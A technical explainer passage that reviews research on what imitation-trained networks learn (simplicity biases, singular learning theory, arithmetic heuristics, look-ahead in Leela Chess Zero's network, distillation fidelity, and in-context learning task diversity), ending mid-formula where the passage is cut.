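The share $P(f)$ also combines every procedure that computes the same function. It can help us compare the player with a planner that retreats, because their functions differ. But we would need the separate volume of each procedure to compare an emulation with a prediction search that gives identical answers.

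### Small weights

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that small weights and short programs are closely related in one kind of network. These networks apply the same layer repeatedly for as long as they need, and store each weight as a multiple of some smallest value $\delta$. For a function $f$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$,

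$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} \qquad \text{as } K(f) \to \infty,$$

where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, each raised to the power $p$. If every nonzero weight has size $\delta$, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in where those weights are, and each location can carry about $\log_2 K(f)$ bits.

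By this formula, a procedure of a million bits would need about 50,000 nonzero weights. But the formula is exact only in the limit, and the construction in Musat's proof needs about 375,000 weights at a million bits. The theorem also describes the best possible network, not the one that training finds. It also doesn't mean that random weights favor short programs. Musat shows that when very large looped networks get independent random weights, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never output anything.

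Looped networks can run for any number of steps, so their weights don't reflect running time. In such a network, weight decay could favor the idealized planner, which has a short description but may evaluate 810,000 positions.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) obtains a different result for residual networks, which have no loops and in which each layer adds its result to its input. The paper defines a norm on the network's weights that gives more importance to weights that affect the output more. Minimizing this norm yields a circuit that fits the data and has at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates.

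This is only a loose preference for small circuits. If emulation is the smallest solution and takes 9,000 gates, the guarantee allows up to 81 million, ignoring constants. A prediction search with 27,000 gates and a planner that looks two moves ahead with 900,000 are both well within that limit, while a planner that looks four moves ahead with 810 million exceeds it. Jacot's norm also isn't the one that ordinary weight decay reduces, and Jacot hasn't proved that gradient descent finds the norm's minimum.

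A standard transformer lies between these cases because it reuses its weights at every token position but has different weights in each layer. It can therefore repeat a calculation in parallel with few extra weights, but needs a new set for each repetition in sequence. If it can run three copies of its player model at different token positions, a prediction search needs hardly more weights than an emulation. A planner that looks further ahead needs more layers, each of which has to learn the same step again. So a preference for small weights probably disfavors deep planning in a single pass more than it disfavors prediction search. This changes if the network writes out its steps, because it then uses all its layers again for every token.

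Developers could also penalize description length directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that such an objective for transformers can, in theory, reach the best possible compression up to a constant as resources grow, but it is hard to optimize effectively.

### The effective number of parameters

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also starts from volume but describes how quickly it shrinks as we demand a lower loss. The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a minimum is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. With $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$ if the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum. If one of two parameters has no effect, $\lambda$ is ½ instead of 1. We can therefore think of $2\lambda$ as the effective number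 of parameters.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this to description length. It proves that a message describing both the model and $n$ examples can be about $\lambda \log n$ longer than one from a sender who already knew the true distribution. The extra length grows with $n$ because more data make it worthwhile to specify each parameter more precisely.

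They compared the theory with Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they estimated $\lambda$ and then rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. When $\lambda$ was larger, the parameters could be rounded less before the loss rose by that amount. Over a large part of training, this relationship was nearly linear, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. This is good evidence that $\lambda$ tracks how compressible the parameters are, although the estimates depend on technical settings and the true values of $\lambda$ are unknown. It doesn't show that training minimizes $\lambda$.

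The theory makes a different prediction about the ban on retreats than the simplicity prior does. Suppose enforcing the ban takes ten effective parameters, which adds 5 to $\lambda$. The version without the ban then saves about $5\log_2 n$ bits, or 50 bits at a thousand examples and 100 at a million. If no example reveals the ban, this advantage keeps growing, whereas under the simplicity prior it stays at 15 bits. If the version without the ban loses 0.05 bits per example on retreat positions, as before, the loss equals the saving at about 1,000 examples instead of 300. As examples accumulate, occasional evidence of the ban still easily outweighs the saving, because the loss grows in proportion to $n$ and the saving grows only with its logarithm.

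### What training reaches first

These measures compare finished solutions, but gradient descent reaches a solution step by step. Networks generally learn simple patterns first. For example, a language model can lower its loss by learning which words are common well before it can follow an argument. Belrose and Pope point to a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. In the Pythia models, $\lambda$ rises as training continues, and so does the description length that Scherlis and Belrose estimate.

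For the player who never retreats, the order could matter a lot. Suppose 6 of 30 legal moves are retreats and an untrained network considers all 30 equally likely. Giving retreats zero probability lowers the loss by $\log_2(30/24) = 0.32$ bits per example, even if no retreat was ever the best move. At that rate, a rule that takes 15 bits to describe saves more than 15 bits after 47 examples. The network doesn't need a separate mechanism for the rule, because training on cross-entropy lowers the score of every move the player doesn't make, and this player never retreats.

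The simplicity argument compared two finished procedures that fit the data equally well, so the ban didn't improve the fit. During training, the network doesn't fit the data yet, and the ban is one of the easiest ways to improve, so an imitator may learn the ban long before it can look ahead. This doesn't apply to a limit such as stopping after one reply, because learning when to stop doesn't improve the fit until the network can look ahead.

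Gradient descent has a harder time reaching a mechanism with several parts. As a toy model, suppose a mechanism has $k$ parts, each with a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and its effect on the output is the product $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k$. Strengthening one part then helps in proportion to the product of the other parts' strengths. With five parts at strength 0.1, the slope for each part is $0.1^4$, or 1/10,000, of the slope for a one-part heuristic that would have the same effect at full strength. The heuristic gets stronger first and removes some of the error that would have strengthened the five-part mechanism.

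Emulating this player is easier than the toy model suggests because each part of the player's calculation improves prediction on its own. A network that only counts the pieces after each move the player could make can predict many captures. Considering the opponent's most obvious reply lets it predict some of the captures the player declines, and considering further replies lets it predict more. Each step lowers the loss and brings the network closer to the player's nine-position calculation. Emulating a long chain of reasoning in one pass is harder if the early steps don't improve prediction until the last one is in place.

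Prediction search over moves is also easy to start learning, since it needs a way to rate each move and the network's last stage already compares the ratings. But a network that has learned to rate moves well directly from the position is a direct mapping, and it gains nothing from a separate search.

Searching over explanations of the player takes more parts, because the network has to represent several possible players, check each against earlier moves, and use the one that fits best. This brings no benefit if the data come from only one player. Even with many players, neither the candidates nor the checking helps much without the other. Gradient descent can more easily start with a shortcut, such as "players who captured early tend to capture again". Improving such shortcuts could lead to something like a search, but the network may also never get past them.

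### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test because it has short algorithms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced individual parts of a model's computation with values from a different problem and observed how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, their main example, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token. Individual neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers.

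Most of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. It takes several rules together to determine the answer. For instance, if one rule favors numbers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, only 158 fits all three.

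About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a heuristic they had defined. To test whether the heuristics mattered, they switched off all the neurons matched to one heuristic. Accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. Switching off several relevant heuristics together reduced accuracy much more.

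Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced. They examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The heuristics present at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the effect at the earlier checkpoints. The researchers suggest that models may get stuck with simple strategies they learn early.

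This is strong evidence for a direct mapping in these models, with two qualifications. The models process each number up to some limit as a single token, so their input doesn't contain the separate digits that column addition uses. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. Also, people defined the heuristics, and a list of ranges and remainders might miss structure that connects them.

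### When networks learn the algorithm

Small networks can learn a compact algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task. It represented each number as an angle, combined the angles using trigonometric identities, and picked the answer from the result. The same method works for every pair of numbers, so the network doesn't have to store a table of answers.

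In experiments like this, a network often memorizes its training examples first and generalizes only much later, which researchers call grokking. Musat explains that weight decay alone can cause the change, without any new data. Once a network has memorized its examples, there is almost no loss left to remove, but weight decay can still shrink its weights. Etienne Boursier and colleagues (2026) theorize that training first reaches the set of solutions that fit the data, then moves within that set toward smaller weights. If the compact algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorized answers, the second stage favors it.

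A language model has less opportunity for this second stage. Arithmetic is a tiny part of its data, and training on other text keeps changing the same weights. Heuristics may also work well enough that replacing them would hardly lower the loss. In the graph experiments by Saparov and colleagues, networks reliably learned a general search algorithm only when simple heuristics failed on the training data. Differences in tokens, data and training time could each help explain why the small transformers learned an algorithm and the language models didn't. The arithmetic experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

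A long second stage could lead an imitator to emulate the player by replacing a loose set of heuristics with the player's actual procedure. It could also have the opposite effect. Once the network predicts the player's moves almost perfectly by looking ahead, the weights that suppress retreats no longer lower the loss much in familiar positions, so weight decay might remove them. The network could then lose the ban on retreats it had learned earlier and become more like the idealized planner, with no visible change in its imitation loss. Testing saved checkpoints on positions where a retreat is best could show whether this happens.

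## What has been found inside networks trained to imitate a searcher?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In training, the network learns to reproduce the search program's choices, so we know that its demonstrator searches. Researchers can examine what the network does when it chooses a move without the search program.

### How Leela's network learns

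Given a position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of winning. The search program uses both to explore possible continuations through Monte Carlo tree search. Each visit starts at the current position and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the resulting value into its estimate for every move along the line.

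Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. At each position, the program takes the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found after that move, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N(a)$ is the number of visits it has had, $N$ is the total for all moves in the position, and $c$ sets how much the network's opinion counts. The program looks first at moves the network considers likely, then increasingly at moves that turn out well.

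Suppose a position has two moves, and the network gives 90% to a quiet move and 10% to a sacrifice. On a scale from −1 (lost) to 1 (won), the quiet move is worth 0.1 and the sacrifice 0.5. If an unvisited move counts as 0 and $c$ is 1.5, the first 11 visits all go to the quiet move. The 12th goes to the sacrifice, which then gets most of the visits because its value is higher.

| Total visits | Quiet move | Sacrifice |
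|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 31% | 69% |
| 800 | 12% | 88% |

When the search stops, these shares become the training target, and gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy between them and the network's policy. After 800 visits, training would push the policy's probability of playing the sacrifice from 10% toward 88%. The improved policy then guides a better search, which supplies better targets. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle as repeatedly distilling search-enabled play back into the model.

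This closely resembles distilling the assisted overseer in amplification, except that a fixed program, rather than a person, combines the model's outputs. Most of the studies examine a network called T82. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that T82 also learned from searches guided by an earlier model.

T82 can't replay the whole search in one pass. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on chess puzzles, it typically took more than 800 visits. Nearly every visit needs a new network evaluation, and which position to evaluate depends on earlier results. Running these evaluations in sequence would take about 12,000 layers, and T82 has 15. But it could still look ahead in some reduced form, or rely entirely on patterns in the current position.

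### Traces of future moves

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of look-ahead in T82, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Researchers can therefore study what it stores about one square at a time.

The test positions came from 900,000 puzzles in which one move clearly wins. About 22,500 were kept because T82 solves them and a smaller, weaker Leela network does not. This selection favors positions where simple heuristics fail. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting both players. If T82 looks ahead, its information about h4 should affect how likely it is to play the knight move.

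Their first test used activation patching, as Nikankin and colleagues did to study arithmetic. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered T82's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran T82 on the original board, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered board.

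Making this substitution at the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, even the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The second test concerned attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between squares. One head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight from the third move's destination to the first's lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing all the other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

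Other heads follow a particular piece's moves. Knight heads, for example, connect squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that continue beyond the third move and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's destination. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after the third move.

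Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's activity. It identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of T82. A probe can find information that a network never uses, but the first two tests show that T82's choice depends on this information.

These results are strong evidence that T82 looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions. They don't reveal the full algorithm it uses, whereas Saparov and colleagues found that their graph networks use path merging. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether T82 compares several lines, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

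### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. A probe could still identify the seventh move's destination better than chance, but with low accuracy. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from later moves, especially in lines that ended in checkmate. In other lines, a different head in the same layer mattered more.

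Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where T82 split its probability about equally between them. Disturbing the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. This suggests that the later consequences of both lines affect the network's choice. But the effects were smaller than with a single line, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

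A newer Leela network, BT4, also appears to process its candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its activity down into features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. Of all the features in the two sets, an average of 7% appeared in both. That share was below 2% in positions where the network was confident.

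This looks more like weighing alternatives than a single line of look-ahead does. But Leela's output stage scores each move from the activity on the squares where it starts and ends, so the architecture makes separate processing of moves more likely. The comparison between moves might also consist only of turning those scores into probabilities.

Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which BT4 underrated a winning move. A queen move gives immediate checkmate, but the network assigned it a probability of only 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture. When they removed one of White's own pawns that played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 92%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. The researchers traced the low probability to features that gave too much weight to defense.

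### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found a similar problem in thousands of positions. They first posted their paper in August 2025 and have since added experiments on Leela's training search. Their method, the logit lens, shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They switch off what T82's layers add after a chosen point and pass the result through the stage that produces the policy. The policies improve with depth. In a tournament, the policy from the second-to-last layer was rated 1,670, and the full network's was rated 2,268.

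In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. The researchers used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network can recognize how the winning line continues.

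In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first just before the final feed-forward step, the last processing before the output stage, so that step moves it out of first place. This counts against luck as the explanation, although an intermediate layer could rank the right move first by chance, since there are many layers and often only a few plausible moves.

### Is the look-ahead intact?

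Look-ahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles much as it does in solved ones, so a failure of look-ahead probably doesn't explain the wrong output. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Setting the single weight in layer 12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

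About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and most of the winning first moves are checks or captures, but in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. When the researchers gave T82 the positions after the winning move and after the network's choice, its value estimate favored the winning move 97% of the time. The network can therefore identify the better position once it is on the board, but its policy does not choose the move that leads to it.

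Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which score properties such as king safety and the opponent's threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a score, then averaged the changes for each layer, weighting each move by the probability that layer gave it. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favored safety.

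They then changed this preference directly. They used gradients to find the direction in the network's activity that made its policy respond more to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity in the second-to-last layer the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. The change recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not in that set.

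This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that the preference explains all of them. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them whatever caused its failures. On the set of 10,000, the same change also let the network solve 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes helped much less. When the researchers steered a very early layer instead, about three quarters of the improvement on recovered puzzles still appeared in the final layer, as we would expect if steering weakened an override in that layer.

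### What would the demonstrator have done?

The preference for safety is poor imitation in these positions, because the search program doesn't share it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the solution. T82's median probability for that move was 16%.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's average share of visits for the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
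| Median probability in the second-to-last layer | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability in the final output | 16% | 80% |
| Loss in the second-to-last layer (nats) | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss in the final output (nats) | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The last layer increases the imitation loss by about 0.5 nats on forgotten puzzles and reduces it by about as much on solved ones. There are more solved puzzles, so the layer still reduces the loss by about 0.23 nats per puzzle across both sets. This helps explain how training could produce a layer that is harmful in thousands of known positions. Sandmann and colleagues think these exact positions probably never occurred in training, and a preference that usually improves the prediction can carry over to positions where it makes the prediction worse.

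The full engine corrects most of the errors because it searches before it moves. It plays the right first move in 54% of forgotten puzzles when it can evaluate eight positions, 92% with 128, and 99% with 2,048. A distilled model that works alone has no search to correct its errors. In amplification, a model could therefore closely match its overseer on average and still reject an answer that the overseer would almost certainly give.

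### Does Leela emulate or predict?

The network has learned to evaluate a move by what follows it, as its demonstrator does. But its look-ahead passes information between squares in a few layers, so it does not replay the tree search, which visits hundreds of positions and revises its estimates after each one. The look-ahead also isn't an exact shortcut like the merged shuffles, because an exact shortcut would match the search's answers on the forgotten puzzles.

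A reliable prediction search would also have chosen the solution in those puzzles, since the demonstrator strongly favored it. The network had information about the winning line and still gave the solution a low probability. If it contains a prediction search, that search either fails to use some of the available evidence or is overridden by heuristics later in the network.

Look-ahead over chess moves is not evidence of a search over predictions, because any accurate predictor of how a search program will distribute its visits has to work out, at least roughly, which lines win. Emulation, prediction search and the idealized planner could all use the same heads for this, but they would differ in how they use the result.

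Leela is a poor test of that difference because its demonstrator, the search, missed the solution in only 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A weaker demonstrator would be more informative. In the earlier example, a search that stops after 11 visits never looks at the sacrifice. Researchers could train one network on such short searches and another on long ones, then compare their intermediate layers. If the first network drops winning sacrifices mainly where its demonstrator would miss them, it has learned the demonstrator's limits. If it drops them regardless of whether its demonstrator would find them, a general preference for quiet moves is the simpler explanation.

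The results so far best fit a mixture of look-ahead and heuristics. T82 looks ahead along some lines and combines the outcome with heuristics about which kinds of move usually turn out well. These heuristics resemble a direct mapping, and they sometimes override the look-ahead even when it is right.

### When a perfect copy is available

A 15-layer network can't match hundreds of evaluations exactly, so some of Leela's errors may be due to limited capacity. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) avoided this limit in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by training a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher with the same architecture. The teacher's own parameters would give a perfect match, so the student had enough capacity to match the teacher exactly.

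Distillation worked as intended for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Given enough training images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. For ResNet-56, a larger network trained to sort pictures into 100 categories, agreement improved with more training images but stayed well below 99%. Agreement was also low for other architectures, a larger image collection and a text task.

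Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations. The training images might not distinguish the teacher from other solutions, or the student might fail to match the teacher even on the training images. They identified the second, a failure of optimization, as a key reason. So even when an exact emulation fits in the network and has the lowest possible loss, gradient descent may not reach it.

They also distinguished fidelity, which is how well the student matches the teacher, from accuracy on the underlying task. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could be more accurate than the teacher, which is only possible if it copies the teacher imperfectly. Adding images raised this kind of student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was instead a more accurate group of three networks, adding images raised both. Good results on a task therefore don't show that an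 imitator has learned its demonstrator's procedure.

A student may learn from its teacher even when its accuracy doesn't improve. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared an independently trained network with distilled students chosen to be no more accurate than it. Images altered to fool the teacher fooled the students more often than they fooled the independent network. The students apparently picked up some of the teacher's particular weaknesses, as we would expect from an emulation but not from an idealized solver.

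Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) later found a similar gap between accuracy and fidelity in language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled larger models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest students by up to 10%. But in mathematics, students that agreed more often with their teachers were not reliably better, and good students did not always reproduce their teachers' written reasoning.

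That study measured reasoning with BLEU, which scores overlap in words and phrases. A student would score low if it used the same method in different words, and could score high by copying phrases without using them. The result is therefore weaker evidence about internal procedures than the tests on Leela. It does show that correct answers and faithful written steps don't always occur together in distillation, as in the experiments with invalid A\* records.

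### Does searching help to predict people?

People also look ahead when they play chess, although much less than Leela's search program does. If a network predicts their moves from patterns alone, adding a search might improve its predictions. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues tested this idea in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). They added a search for strong moves to a network that imitates people, and penalized the search for departing too far from the network's predictions.

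In its simplest form, this approach gives a move the probability

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\; e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the imitation network's prediction, $Q(a)$ is the value found by search, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network gives a tempting capture 50%, a solid move 40% and a third move 10%, and the search values them at −0.2, 0.2 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the solid move rises to 58% and the capture falls to 32%. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the solid move gets more than 99%.

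A moderate $\lambda$ can correct a prediction when most players would notice that the capture is bad. A very small $\lambda$ brings the imitator close to the idealized planner. Jacob and colleagues found that this kind of search predicted human moves in chess and Go better than the imitation network alone, and also played better. Monroe and colleagues report that the improvement in predicting chess moves was slight.

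More recent results suggest that a network can learn most of this benefit without an external search. Allie, a 2025 model of human chess players, searches longer in positions where people tend to think longer. Monroe and colleagues compared it with their own model, Maia-3, which chooses a move in a single pass. They tested the models on 884,049 positions from online games and scored each by how often its top choice was the move the person played.

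| Model | Parameters | External search | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

Search improved Allie's score by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 1,800 positions. The largest Maia-3 scored 1.2 points higher than Allie did with search, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of search because Maia-3's architecture is designed for the geometry of the chessboard and it trained on different games. Search might also improve Maia-3.

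The external search in these experiments rates moves by how good they are, so it isn't a search for the most accurate prediction. It adds some of the look-ahead that people do, which makes the combined system more like an emulation as long as the search stays within human limits. Maia-3 may do some of this look-ahead internally, but we can't tell from a high score alone.

Maia-3 also predicted moves much better when given the previous seven positions along with the current one. Going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. Earlier positions can show what a player is planning or tends to overlook, but a network can use them whether or not it searches over explanations of the player.

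### Predicting choices outside games

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. For *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

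The older cognitive models contain explicit proposals about how people learn, remember and decide. Centaur contains none, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it reproduces human reasoning or predicts the results in other ways. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued for the second view, partly because of a memory test. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256, far more than an emulation of human memory should.

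Researchers at Zhejiang University changed the instructions instead. In one test, they replaced the task description with a request to choose option A. Centaur often kept giving answers that fitted the original task, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the remaining text. But the people in its training data rarely if ever received such a request, so the test may show how Centaur behaves on unfamiliar input more than how it makes its usual predictions. The memory test is more direct evidence against emulation, because it shows that Centaur lacks a limit that people are well known to have in that task.

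## What does more varied training data change?

Leela's network learned from one kind of demonstrator playing one game, while Centaur learned from many people in many kinds of experiment. As the variety of situations grows, a network needs more capacity to store answers for them. When the demonstrators vary too, the network also has to work out whose behavior it is predicting.

### More situations

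Suppose a direct mapping needs 200 bits of patterns for each family of positions, such as openings or endgames. Emulating the player who never retreats takes 400 bits, however many families there are. Searching for the most accurate prediction takes 430 bits, because it also has to compare candidates.

| Families of positions | Direct mapping (bits) | Emulation (bits) | Prediction search (bits) |
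|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 430 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 430 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 400 | 430 |

The direct mapping is the shortest with one family and by far the longest with a hundred families. The gap between emulation and prediction search stays at 30 bits however many families there are, because both are reusable procedures. This kind of variety therefore counts against direct mapping but doesn't favor search over emulation. The same is true of the varied tasks in Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits, which make learning possible with a smaller circuit than storage needs. It is also true of the balanced training graphs that led small transformers to learn path merging.

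A direct mapping can also leave out rare families, with higher loss on those examples. If a family makes up 1 in 100,000 examples and missing it adds 5 bits of loss each time, the loss saved by learning its patterns matches the 200 bits needed to encode them only after 4 million examples. So a dataset can contain many kinds of situation and still put little pressure on the network to handle most of them.

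More varied data also doesn't distinguish emulation from the idealized planner or from prediction search unless it includes cases where their predictions differ, such as positions where a retreat is best or records with clues the player never had. Adding a thousand new openings, for example, might not add any such cases.

### More demonstrators

Now suppose half the games come from the player who never retreats and half from a player who retreats in 90% of the positions where retreating is best. The network isn't told who is playing. In the first such position, the most accurate prediction is a 45% chance of a retreat. If the player doesn't retreat, the probability that this is the player who never retreats rises from 50% to 91%, and the predicted chance of a retreat in the next such position falls to 8%. If the player doesn't retreat there either, the predicted chance falls below 1%.

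To make these predictions, a network has to use earlier moves as evidence of who is playing, so emulating only one of the players isn't enough. A search over explanations is useful for this. Once the network has identified the player, it can still run that player's rules, so having many demonstrators favors inference about the demonstrator without ruling out emulation.

The network could make this inference by storing a description of every demonstrator in the training data and checking which ones fit. Or it could learn the range of demonstrators and estimate each new one from that range. The two methods' predictions are similar for demonstrators in the training data but can differ greatly for one that isn't.

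### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice with very simple demonstrators. It studied in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its input without changing its parameters. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, and the correct response to an input of eight numbers was their weighted sum plus some noise. A transformer saw up to 16 inputs from the same task and had to predict the response to each one using the earlier input-response pairs. We can think of each task as a demonstrator and the earlier pairs as a record of its past behavior.

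The researchers trained the transformer only on a fixed pool of randomly drawn tasks, then compared it with two ideal predictors. The first averages the weight lists of all the tasks in the pool, giving more influence to tasks that better explain the pairs so far. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights directly from the pairs while pulling them toward zero. It is the best method for tasks drawn from the full range, including those outside the pool.

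With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The effect of adding training examples per task changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more examples generally made the transformer specialize more in the pool. Above it, more examples made it more like ridge regression, although specializing would have given a lower training loss.

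The pool didn't have to cover the space of possible tasks for this to happen. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of weights. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which fits the idea that a preference for simple solutions drives the change.

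### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula that predicts when a transformer will use each method. They trained small transformers in three settings:

- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next one.
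- **Linear regression.** The task is the one that Raventós and colleagues used, with some different settings.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item with one of two labels. The network sees noisy versions of several items with their labels, then a noisy copy of one of them without its label, which it has to supply.

In each setting, a memorizing predictor $M$ uses the tasks in the training pool, and a generalizing predictor $G$ uses only the distribution they came from. For the urns, $M$ averages the proportions of the training urns, weighting each urn by how well it explains the draws. $G$ adds one imaginary ball of each type to the draws and uses the resulting proportions. With eight types and 4 red balls in 10 draws, it gives red a probability of 5/18, or about 28%. In classification, $M$ outputs the label of the most similar stored item, while $G$ copies labels from similar items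 in the input.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it gradually updated the odds between these two predictors. After $N$ training steps on a pool of $D$ tasks, the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

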